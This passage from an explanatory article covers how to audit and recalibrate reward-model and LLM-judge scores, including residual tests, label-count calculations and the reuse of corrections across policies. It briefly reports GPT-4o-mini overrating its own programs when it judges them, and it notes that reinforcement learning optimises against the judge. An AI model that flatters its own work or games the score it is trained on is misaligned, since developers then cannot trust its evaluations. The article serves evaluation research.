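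The other three new policies passed the residual test, but the unhelpful one failed, with a mean residual of −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting to subtracting 0.31 from that policy's estimate, because subtraction corrects only the average. A deliberately bad policy is easy to detect, but they found a subtler failure when GPT-4o-mini judged its own computer programs. The mean residual was −0.065, so the model overrated its own work by 6.5 points even after the correction.

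An audit with human judgements is likely to need more labels than one with GPT-5 ratings to reach the same precision, because people probably disagree with one another more than repeated ratings from GPT-5 would.

### How many labels does an audit need?

A mean residual of zero doesn't establish calibration at every score, because errors can cancel. Suppose four-fifths of a policy's responses have an estimated approval probability of 0.60 and an actual approval rate of 65%, while the rest have an estimate of 0.95 and an actual rate of 75%. The estimates and the approval rates both average 67%, so the mean residual is zero. But a system that sends only responses with estimates above 0.9 would overestimate their approval rate by 20 points, and best-of-N would favour the same responses.

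An audit therefore needs labels at the scores that the system acts on. If the predicted approval rate is $p_0$ and the real one is $p_1$, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

yes-or-no labels. The table applies this to several audits.

| What the audit should detect | Predicted | Real | Labels |
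|---|---|---|---|
| A 31-point error in the average | 0.75 | 0.44 | 17 |
| A 10-point error in the average | 0.75 | 0.65 | 156 |
| A 5-point error in the average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 610 |
| A 5-point error in the top scores, labelling only those | 0.90 | 0.85 | 316 |
| A 5-point error in the top tenth, labelling at random | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3,160 |

Checking 50 to 200 yes-or-no labels per policy would easily catch an unhelpful model but usually miss a 5-point error. Graded ratings such as GPT-5's can vary less around the prediction, and then fewer labels are enough. About 140 yes-or-no labels can estimate a 90% approval rate to within five points, but a test with that margin of error would miss a 5-point error about half the time, which is why the figure for the top scores is higher, at 316.

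Passing the test is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 50 labels, the test would miss a gap between 0.90 and 0.85 about three times out of four, and a developer who collects fewer labels is even more likely to pass. It is safer to report the confidence interval for the residual and reuse the correction only if the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen in advance.

Every checkpoint in training is a new policy and needs its own audit. Checking the top scores at ten checkpoints would take about 3,160 labels, and more if the developer also wants separate results for code, law and cooking. Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty might help the developer decide which responses to label first, but the audit also needs a random sample, or at least known selection probabilities, to avoid a biased result.

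### Was the score ever a probability?

If every new policy needs fresh human labels, one can object that the score was never a probability in its own right. Isotonic regression would also turn response length into a calibrated estimate of approval on a labelled sample, but that wouldn't make length a probability. The probability comes from the labels and applies to the policy and group of people they came from. Using the score also doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed by much. On single answers, the recalibrated Skywork model's Brier score was only 13% lower than that of a constant prediction, so using its scores alongside fresh labels could reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a new policy's average accuracy by only about 13%.

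The objection is right about what the score means, but the score is still useful. A few hundred labels can show that people approve of 80% of a policy's responses, but not which of the next 10,000 responses to withhold. To decide that, a developer needs an estimate for each response, and even an imperfect score provides one with very little compute.

Reusing a correction can also save far more than 13%. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction to 250 labelled responses from the base policy and used it to rank all five policies. They ordered 99% of the pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 rate everything, though audits would add 10% to 20% to the cost at first. The average over all their settings, some with far fewer prompts, was 94%, compared with 91% for raw judge scores. Most of the benefit was in the absolute levels of the scores, which matter when a developer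 compares a policy with a fixed standard.

The savings depend on how often the correction still works after the policy changes. It still worked with a new system prompt and with a larger model, but neither change involved optimising against the judge. Reinforcement learning does, so a developer who trains on the score has more reason to expect the correction to fail and needs to audit more often.
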